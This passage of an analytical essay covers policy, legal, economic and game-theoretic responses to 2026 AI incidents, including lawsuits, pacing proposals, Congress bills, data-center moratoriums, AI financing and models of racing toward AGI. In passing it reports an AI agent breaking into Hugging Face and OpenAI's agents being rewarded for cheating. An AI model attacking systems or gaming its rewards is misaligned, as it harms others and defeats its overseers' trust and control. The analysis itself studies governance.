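On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it gives the companies' lawyers a reason to advise against a joint pause, which makes separate, smaller pauses more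 likely.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, careless testing could become expensive for every developer. But the case would probably take years to decide, and developers could respond by securing their tests better without slowing their training.

The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine developers and restrict their access to the European market. Those powers were in the law before the break-in. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

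Other international responses were weaker. On November 9, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web, the agreement has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that on November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

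### Proposals for a speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a more specific plan with five principles. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses each of them. The first three principles would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and resident evaluators with much the same access as employees. The other two would limit how quickly AI can improve itself and give the government power to block risky training.

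Amodei proposed that the law require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a company takes 120 days to build each model with the previous model's help, a 90-day wait would stretch each step to 210 days and slow progress by about 43%. If AI help later cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress by 75%. A waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI development is fastest. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

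Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of only 14 days. In the same example, a wait of this length would slow progress by about 10% at first and 32% later. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI's summer pause may not have affected pretraining.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. He has a point, because small developers would find it harder than Anthropic to afford required audits and resident evaluators. But a waiting period for the strongest models would mostly restrict the leading companies, including Anthropic. Investors did not seem worried about that, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh.

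Also on November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). According to The Next Web, the central idea was that companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring ability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

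Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The measure would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its text prediction. That would be unfortunate, since reinforcement learning had sometimes rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating.

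### Bills in Congress

In mid-September, the Senate had three AI proposals, and senators said none was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most drastic measure (Roll Call, 2026, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*). It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

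Whether a ban like that would stop any current training depends on how the law defines superintelligence. The word became more confusing six days later, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

By early December, Congress had three more detailed proposals, which Hashim and colleagues compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

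| Proposal | Who would test models | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | A license before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, and possible limits on how fast abilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the first bill to deal directly with pacing and with AI that improves itself. It would let the regulator limit the growth of a model's abilities, or the resources used to develop it, and require "meaningful human oversight", which could rule out fully automated AI research. It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take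 effect only after 18 months.

### No binding limit on training

By early December, neither the US government nor any of the international efforts described here had placed a new binding limit on AI training in response to the incidents.

| Kind of response | Examples | Effect on training by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Words | July letter, Coxon's warning, Amodei's September essay, White House accord, Paris Call, Guterres's appeal | No required slowdown |
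| Lawsuits and investigations | Antitrust suit, California's suit, planned EU investigations | No required slowdown |
| Proposals | Amodei's plan, OpenAI's capability limits, bills in Congress | None yet |
| Voluntary restrictions | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's 14-day wait and delayed pretraining | Some delays, mostly of weeks |
| Binding limits | None on training | None |

The US government was already willing to control releases. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licenses would in effect formalize the way the Trump administration currently approves models. But as with the June order, a company can keep training its next model while it waits for approval.

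The incidents probably changed the minds of executives and legislators more than those of voters. A poll by the newsletter *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, but most voters already wanted one in 2023, before any AI agent had broken into another company. The heads of the leading AI companies began to agree with them publicly only in 2026.

Gwern's argument therefore looks too pessimistic about this case. Many influential people treated an attack that hurt nobody as a serious warning, though some of them, including Amodei, had worried about AI for years. Yudkowsky and Soares were partly right that people would draw the wrong lesson. The White House accord mostly treats the incidents as monitoring failures that companies can fix with better controls, while the July letter was about the larger danger that automated research would advance too fast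 for humans to control.

Soares's prediction about governments has been correct so far, but only five months have passed, and the first general treaty on reactor safety came eight years after Chernobyl. One reader of Soares's post had suggested that a warning might persuade the leading companies to slow down even if policy never changed, which could give safety researchers a couple of extra years. The companies did slow down without any new law, but this added only weeks.

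A law would take much longer. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to Parekh. That should improve the bills' chances, but Trump could still veto them. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law that January, most of its measures would not take effect until July 2028, two years after the break-in.

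## Job losses, data-center limits and financial shocks as brakes

No government had put a new binding limit on AI training by early December 2026, but New York had restricted the data centers that training needs. On July 14, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Governor Kathy Hochul paused some state permits for large data centers to allow time to write rules protecting the power grid, water supplies and neighboring communities.

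Economic harm could slow AI development in three ways. Voters can block the data centers that house the chips. Workers and legislators can restrict how employers use AI, which reduces how much customers pay for AI. Investors can stop supplying the money that buys the chips. People can support any of these without believing that AI might escape human control.

### New York's pause

Hochul's order covers data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 50,000 homes. The state's environmental agency must put on hold their applications for certain air, water and wetland permits, including those that were incomplete on July 14. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause Under Executive Order* (2026) notes two large gaps. The order doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go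 ahead. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI company might argue that a cluster for training models counts as research, though Hochul presumably meant universities.

Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but the order keeps it in place until another agency finishes a study of data centers' environmental effects, and that study has no deadline.

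State legislators wanted a stricter pause and on June 4 had passed a one-year moratorium on state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ expected Hochul to veto it. She won re-election in November, and the bill had still not reached her by December 2, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

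Developers had asked to connect more than 12 gigawatts (GW) of data centers to New York's grid, about 18 times what was running in New York and New Jersey together at the end of 2025. Many of those data centers would probably not have been built even without the state's pause. The two states had only 657 megawatts (MW) in operation, compared with 11,275 MW in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*. A pause in Virginia would therefore matter far more.

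### Hundreds of smaller limits

Most state legislatures that considered a moratorium had not passed one by July 1. Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?* lists 15 states with such bills. The bills had failed in six states and were pending in six more, and Virginia had carried its bill over. Maine's governor had vetoed one, and New York's was awaiting the governor's decision.

Local governments were much more willing to act. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* counted more than 100 local governments with bans or restrictions by August 2026. Adhikari's (2026) *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* counted 632 jurisdictions in September. LandGate's *Navigating Data Center Moratoriums & Finding Regulatory Certainty* counts more than 700, including proposed and expired moratoriums. The last two counts come from companies that sell data to developers,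 who buy more of it when they are worried.

Large projects had been proposed in some of these places. More than 350 people came to a New York town's board meeting to oppose a 300 MW data center, and the board unanimously approved a moratorium, according to the Rockefeller Institute. Gibraltar, Michigan, imposed a one-year pause when a 100 MW project had been proposed at a former steel plant (S&P Global (2026)). Many other towns probably had no project to stop, so the number of moratoriums is a poor measure of how much capacity they affect.

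The value of disrupted projects is a better guide. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects worth about $130 billion from January to March. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the next quarter. According to The Information, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of data-center capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the projects disrupted in the two quarters total about 4 GW. The true figure would be higher if the project values exclude chips, and lower if some projects were counted in both quarters.

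### Canceled, delayed or moved?

"Blocked or delayed" covers everything from a canceled project to a postponed hearing. Cancellations are rarer. Blackridge Research's *How Data Center Moratoriums Are Reshaping Global Site Selection* counts 25 cancellations over local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024.

Canceling a building does not necessarily reduce the number of chips in use, because the developer can install them elsewhere. None of these counts tracks where the chips end up. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that how soon a data center gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do, which gives companies a strong reason to move quickly. A developer facing a year's wait in New York would do better to build in a state that has power available. Other developers have stayed to fight, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers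 being built in their community* reports that some are already winning.

Most data-center projects blocked so far have probably moved or been postponed, with some added expense and months of delay. Moving gets harder as more places limit data centers. In May, Gallup found that nearly three-quarters of Americans opposed data centers in their area, including over 60% of Republicans, so developers cannot avoid opposition simply by moving to Republican-leaning states.

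### Jobs

Layoffs that employers blame on AI are still a small part of the American labor market. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with well over a million layoffs and dismissals in a normal month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America.

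The count could be too high or too low. An executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that weak sales made necessary, which would inflate it, and it misses companies that quietly stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. In any case, the public fears far greater job losses than have been counted. In a 2025 Pew survey, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

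Unions have mostly bargained over how employers use AI. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios cannot require them to use AI or treat AI-written text as source material, which could have reduced writers' pay and credit. The contract did not stop anyone from training better models, and neither would a 2025 California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, which would have kept employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. California issued an order on job displacement in 2026, but a state can help displaced workers, or slow their replacement, without affecting AI research.

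Limits on use could still slow development indirectly, because AI companies borrow against the revenue they expect. If banks, hospitals and law firms could not replace staff with AI, they would buy less of it. But AI companies could keep using their own models for research, as OpenAI does on a large scale. A limit on use would therefore have to cover much of the economy before it noticeably slowed the development of the leading models.

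Workers also disagree about data centers. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that campaigned for New York's moratorium, listed the threat to jobs among its reasons. The national plumbers' and pipefitters' union opposed the moratorium because its members would lose work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centers are 319,000 above trend, more than all the layoffs it attributes to AI. For now, the building boom therefore gives some unions a direct interest in AI's growth.

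### Borrowed money

The largest cloud companies used to pay for data centers out of their own earnings, but their spending has grown faster than those earnings. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026, while their cash from operations grew 23%. If those trends continued, their combined capital spending would exceed their cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, while Microsoft would not reach it until 2028.

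Outside investors have covered the difference. The five companies had raised $255 billion from them by June 2026, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). That is about a third of the roughly $730 billion that analysts expected big technology companies to spend on AI in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside money even more, since neither has an older business to support it. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced how Anthropic obtained computing power worth several times its revenue. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, the company announced a $50 billion building plan. Most of the money came in two parts:

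- Chips: investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt.
- Buildings: developers borrowed $15.2 billion for five data centers with 1.43 GW of capacity. A company called Fluidstack rents them on Anthropic's behalf, and Google promises to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying.

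The guarantees matter because lenders have little evidence of how Anthropic would perform in a bad year. They accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not guarantee, partly because that debt is also repaid last. In August, before investors changed their minds about what AI companies are worth, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to stop the growth of computing power soon.

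### The sell-off of fall 2026

Technology shares fell a little in mid-September after AI executives called for a slowdown (CBS News, *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*, 2026). After the midterm elections, the S&P 500 dropped 4.4% as investors sold AI shares because voters had backed limits on data centers, according to Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). By November 20, Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since October 6 and the Nasdaq index had lost 17.9% (Bomey, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, 2026).

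Investors, as well as voters, can slow AI development. Nvidia's chief executive was leaving, and investors doubted that customers could keep spending so much, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Political limits can also make financing more expensive. A moratorium makes it less certain that a data center will open on time and start earning rent, so lenders have reason to charge more for every project, including those in towns that welcome data centers.

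A fall in share prices leaves existing chips in place. Nvidia had just reported a strong quarter. Lenders are releasing the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027, so purchases arranged before the fall could continue for months after it. The damage would come later, if companies could no longer sell new shares or borrow at affordable rates.

Suppose the five cloud companies lost all outside funding and could spend only what they earned. If their spending then grew 23% a year instead of 70%, after two years it would be about half of what the old trend would have produced. Their computing power would fall short of the trend by a smaller share, because their older chips would still work. Under the square-root rule used in the amateur Taiwan simulation, research would be at most 28% slower than on trend.

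That crash scenario is mild because it assumes that the companies would spend every available dollar on AI and that their earnings would keep growing. In a more severe crash, AI start-ups that rent chips from Amazon or Microsoft would go out of business, and the cloud companies might cut their own spending. Even if they halved it, they would still be adding chips, but more slowly, so a crash would delay AI progress without stopping it.

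### Who would be left?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could survive a crash because they have income from advertising, software and retail. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a harder time. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, but the company would still owe fixed rent on its chips and buildings if sales fell.

The guarantees also affect who would get those chips. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale, most likely to whichever AI developer still had cash. At Lake Mariner, the largest New York site, Google could take over Fluidstack's lease on a data center built for Google's competitor. A crash could therefore leave nearly as many chips running, with fewer companies controlling them.

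The government might buy a failed company instead. The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who has no connection to the senator's ownership bill, proposed this in August in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that the best models lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source rivals give away similar ones. If investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, Schneier and Sanders want researchers to work in public laboratories supervised by Congress, and public utilities to run the computers. Executives and investors would get no bailout.

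Their plan is meant to slow the race as well as rescue its products. They would limit training according to its cost and benefit to the public, and stop pursuing AI that replaces people. But they would also cut researchers' pay to civil-service levels and let those who are dissatisfied leave for private companies. Many of the best researchers might then go to Google or Meta, which would keep racing.

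Readers of the essay raised two other objections. One was that private buyers would take over what was left, so taxpayers would not need to. Private buyers probably would take the chips and the staff, but they would be the few companies with enough cash, which would make development more concentrated. The other objection was that an administration could use a public AI agency to control people. Congressional oversight would be weak protection if the president's party controlled Congress.

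A government purchase would at least be cheaper after a crash than at the $1.8 trillion or so that investors thought the two companies were worth earlier in 2026. These are rough judgments of how different crashes would turn out:

| Event | Growth of computing power | Leading American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices fall but lending continues | Little change | About the same number |
| Outside money dries up | Much slower after a year or two | Fewer, mostly with other businesses |
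| A rival takes over a failed company's chips | A short interruption | One fewer |
| The government buys a failed company | Depends on Congress's budget | The same number, one of them public |

### Which shortage comes first?

The effects of opposition to data centers are easily confused with those of an electricity shortage. Gradient Flow's *The Gap Between the Press Release and the Power Grid* reports that only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW of American capacity announced for 2026 was under construction. It attributes the gap to shortages of electricity, transformers, memory chips and skilled builders. Developers had also become more cautious before most of the moratoriums. They added 25 GW to their plans in the last quarter of 2025, half as much as in the previous quarter (Munis 2026, in Fortune).

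A town that rejects a data center may therefore be stopping a project that could not have obtained power for years. Scarce power is also part of why people object to data centers, because they expect it to make electricity more expensive. If utilities built enough power plants and made data centers pay for them, some of the opposition would probably fade.

The leading developers are also better protected than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power goes to uses other than frontier AI, so if computing power ran short, a company such as OpenAI could outbid other customers for it. Backlash would first affect businesses that cannot pay as much.

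The growth of the largest data centers shows no sign of slowing so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in September 2026 that the record power capacity of a single data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But the largest sites take up to two years to build, so those opening in 2026 mostly got their permits before the backlash grew. If the moratoriums of 2026 slow the development of the leading models, the effect should appear mainly in 2027 and 2028.

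By then, local limits might have spread to states such as Virginia and Texas, which would make projects harder to move. In 2026, shortages of power and equipment probably slowed computing growth more than voters did, and investors had only begun to slow it.

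## Why a shared danger may not slow a race

Voters and investors can slow AI development from outside, but developers may not slow down on their own, even if a warning event convinces them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought. The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that they would not slow down for a disaster that would hurt every competitor equally. Holding back does not protect a developer, because a rival's AI could ruin it just as thoroughly as its own AI could.

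### Tan's two thresholds

In Tan's model, two sides, which could be companies or countries, compete to deploy the first AGI. The side that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their prospects depend on five quantities:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- I is the leader's cost of deploying it.
- π is the probability that it is safe, which rises with time spent on safety research.
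- D is the loss each side suffers if it is unsafe.
- S is the follower's share of V. Tan expects this to be close to zero, because the first AGI would give its owner lasting dominance.

The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A side that is sure its rival will deploy can only choose between leading and following. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better if (1 − 2S)πV is greater than I. Each side therefore wants to deploy first once V exceeds the racing threshold:

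I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Deploying is profitable in its own right only if the leader's payoff is above zero. Nothing cancels D in that calculation, so V has to exceed a break-even threshold that rises with the size of the disaster:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Suppose that deployment costs 10, has an 80% chance of being safe and leaves the follower with nothing.

| | D = 50 | D = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
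| Break-even threshold | 25 | 37.5 |
| Gap | 12.5 | 25 |

If AGI is worth 20 and D is 50, the leader can expect to lose 4 and the follower 10. Both sides therefore hurry to deploy an AGI that neither would deploy without a rival. If D is 100, the expected losses rise to 14 and 20, but leading is still better by 6.

Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Its width is the break-even threshold minus the racing threshold. Tan is right that a worse disaster widens the range, although the paper subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order and so gets the sign wrong.

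In the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A country can usually expect to avoid a nuclear war if it does not launch a nuclear attack, so fear of such a war is a reason to wait. But it can still suffer from someone else's AGI even if it deploys none itself.

A worse disaster can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first then seems to cut the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points. If D is 50, that reduction is worth 5, and the racing threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 100, the threshold falls to zero, so each side would deploy even a worthless AGI to stop the other from deploying.

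### What a warning could change

Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race by itself, because it would raise people's estimates of D but leave the winner's prize unchanged. But developers can also learn from an accident that their own AI is less likely to be safe, which lowers π. In Tan's formula, halving π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the racing threshold to 25, because a leader that will probably fail has less to win. If the value of AGI doubled every year, deployment would be delayed by up to a year. Racing would still be a bad bet, since the break-even threshold at D = 50 would rise from 25 to 100.

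A warning slows the race only if developers believe it applies to their own systems. Suppose an accident at one company leads its rival to put that company's chance of safe deployment at 0.6, while still putting its own at 0.8. If D is 50, the rival's racing threshold falls to zero. It was easier for developers to believe a warning applied to them in 2026, when Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own after OpenAI's.

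Regulation that follows a warning can also slow the race, even if nobody's estimate of π changes. If required safety tests raised the leader's cost from 10 to 20, the racing threshold would again double to 25. Tan's argument therefore holds for warnings that change only D, but real accidents will often change other variables too.

### If the rival might wait

The racing threshold assumes that the rival will deploy if you don't. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. But the rival faces the same choice, and if neither side deploys, both get zero, which is better than an expected loss of 4. The next table shows each side's best choice in the earlier example with D = 50, assuming that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first.

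| Value of AGI | If the rival waits | If the rival tries to deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Wait | Wait |
| 12.5 to 25 | Wait | Deploy |
| 25 to 37.5 | Deploy | Deploy, though both would be better off if neither did |
| Above 37.5 | Deploy | Deploy |

Between 25 and 37.5, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. Between 12.5 and 25, it is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to make the same choice as the other.

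Tan's suicide region is therefore the range in which an agreement to wait could hold without punishment, as long as each side trusted the other. A worse disaster widens that range. If D rises from 50 to 100, the race for an AGI worth 30 changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. Fear of a larger disaster can therefore help to end a race, but only if each side has some assurance that its rival will also wait.

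*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates how likely a disaster must be for such an agreement to hold. The probability must exceed 50% if a disaster is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect these figures, because a side whose rival waits is in no danger of losing.

The probability of disaster needed to deter a side from breaking a pause agreement is very different if a disaster is no worse than defeat, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assumes for simplicity. If victory is worth ten times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and a side that breaks the agreement is sure to win, the probability must be above 90%. People who agree about the probability can therefore still disagree about whether a pause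 is possible, because some consider extinction much worse than losing to China and others do not.

Monitoring could provide the missing assurance. Tan expects it to reduce the pressure to race while the rival is clearly far from AGI. Near the end of the race, it could increase that pressure, because a side that sees its rival about to deploy may rush to deploy an unfinished system first.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of losing everything, to a maximum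 of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, but the researchers had not planned that second analysis in advance. Online volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from executives or governments.

### Models in which restraint can pay

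Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. A careful country has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. Careful development by both is stable if:

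c > (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24, so a c of 30 would deter a country whose rival is careful. If the rival is already accelerating, the country faces c whatever it does, so accelerating is better by 24 however large c is. The danger therefore cancels out here too, but only when a country expects its rival to race.

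Abraham and colleagues mention that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that reduces the advantage of rushing. In the same example, if accelerating gave a country a 60% chance of winning instead of 80%, the gain would fall from 24 to 8, and a much smaller danger would keep both countries careful.

In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose c is only 15, which is 9 too little to deter acceleration. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development can still be stable if it earns at least slightly more than 1 extra per round. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn more than 9 extra. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that accumulating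 dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel and colleagues are more optimistic about restraint. In their model, a state can either race, which carries a 15% risk of disaster, or pause, which carries none. The pause is temporary, so a state that pauses might still develop superintelligence first, and would do so safely. Pausing can therefore reduce the danger even if its rival races.

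Their formulas give thresholds for how harmful a disaster must be before pausing is the better choice. Suppose two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and the stronger competitor usually wins. The harm must then exceed about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory if the rival pauses, and about 8.9 times that value if the rival races. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

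One state may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both raced or both paused, and a disaster would be twice as bad as a safe victory would be good. The leader would pause even if the other state raced, and the other state would race in the hope of catching up.

This kind of pause is unusually attractive because it removes all risk and still leaves a state about an 18% chance of beating an equally capable rival that races. A moratorium that actually stopped development would take away that chance, and a real pause might not make the eventual system completely safe.

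*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that every company's AI development adds to the danger, not just the winner's. A company that slows down therefore lowers the risk for everyone, including itself.

| Model | Can a side that holds back still win? | Can it reduce the danger while its rival races? |
|---|---|---|
| Tan | No | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Sometimes | No |
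| Roussel and colleagues | Sometimes | Yes, by winning safely |
| Gan | Sometimes | Yes, by adding less danger itself |

When a rival is racing, the size of the disaster has no effect on a developer's choice to race only in models of the race where holding back cannot reduce the danger. That assumption is reasonable for a disaster that only the first AGI could cause, but it does not fit the incidents of 2026. Those involved several companies' AI models, and each company could have made them less likely by testing more carefully.

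### Liability and prize-sharing

The danger also stops canceling out if only the leader has to pay a cost. Tan calculates that the leader's liability for an unsafe AGI should be twice the loss to each side, or 100 if D is 50. The racing threshold then rises to 37.5, the point at which deployment starts to benefit the two sides combined. Losses to everyone else would justify an even larger liability.

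Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. The deposit could be smaller than Tan's formula implies, because the formula assumes the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a 20% chance in the example, while a developer that deployed without certification would be certain to forfeit its deposit. A certain loss of 20 should deter a developer as much as a 20% chance of losing 100.

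Ordinary liability works only if companies can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could cover. Twenty billion dollars is about 2% of investors' 2026 valuation of Anthropic. A pandemic like Covid-19 would cost far more than any AI company could pay.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses a nonprofit insurer through which the leading AI companies would cover one another. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, but the companies would again share the cost. Unless riskier companies paid higher premiums, part of that cost would cancel, just as D does. The paper also cites a proposal for larger punitive damages after near misses, which would make a warning event expensive for the company that caused it.

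A higher personal risk did not clearly deter the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, so liability might still deter companies less than the formula predicts.

Another approach is to reduce what the winner gains by being first. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", under which the winner shares its profits from AGI. If D is 50, guaranteeing the follower one third of the value would close the gap between the thresholds. If D is 100, the follower would need 40%. The share never has to exceed half, because two sides that split the prize equally have no reason to hurry.

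Some sharing may happen without an agreement, since leading AI companies have often overtaken one another and none has won the whole market by being first. If the follower expected a quarter of the value, the racing threshold would already double to 25. But profits are easier to share than power. A government that feared military domination might not be satisfied with a third of the profits, and a winner with lasting dominance could break its promise to share.

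Gan estimates how much each approach could achieve in an illustrative race between three companies. With no restraint, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Change to the race | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Each company bears the full danger it adds, as with ideal liability | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| One speed for every company, chosen for their joint benefit | 6% |

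These figures suggest that prize-sharing would help more than liability, but they depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. The 75% initial risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the speed in that example. If the initial risk is 25% instead, competition for the prize accounts for slightly less than half of the avoidable risk, so liability would matter about as much.

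Restraint by one company does not reliably slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that if enough firms compete, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) explains that in this model, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly can get its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may respond by slowing down or speeding up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would keep without winning it. Even when they slow down, they do so only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every company.

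## Comparing the responses with the pace of AI progress

A rule that applies to every company usually takes longer to arrange than a pause by one company, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. The time between a warning event and a change in what developers do has ranged from about a day to several years.

| Trigger | Who responded | Response lag | Duration | Effect on speed | Effect on polarity |
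|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter, 1939 | US government | 3 years | Until the war ended | Much faster | One Allied project, then a four-year US monopoly |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Governments | 5 months for two conventions, 8 years for a general safety treaty | Decades in some countries | Slower, mostly in Europe | Construction shifted toward East Asia |
| Uber crash, 2018 | Uber, then Arizona | None for Uber, 8 days for Arizona | 9 months | Little | Little |
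| Cruise crash, 2023 | California | 22 days | Until GM quit, 14 months after the crash | Little | Two leading US companies became one |
| Sydney, 2023 | Microsoft | Under 2 weeks | Loosened within weeks | None | None |
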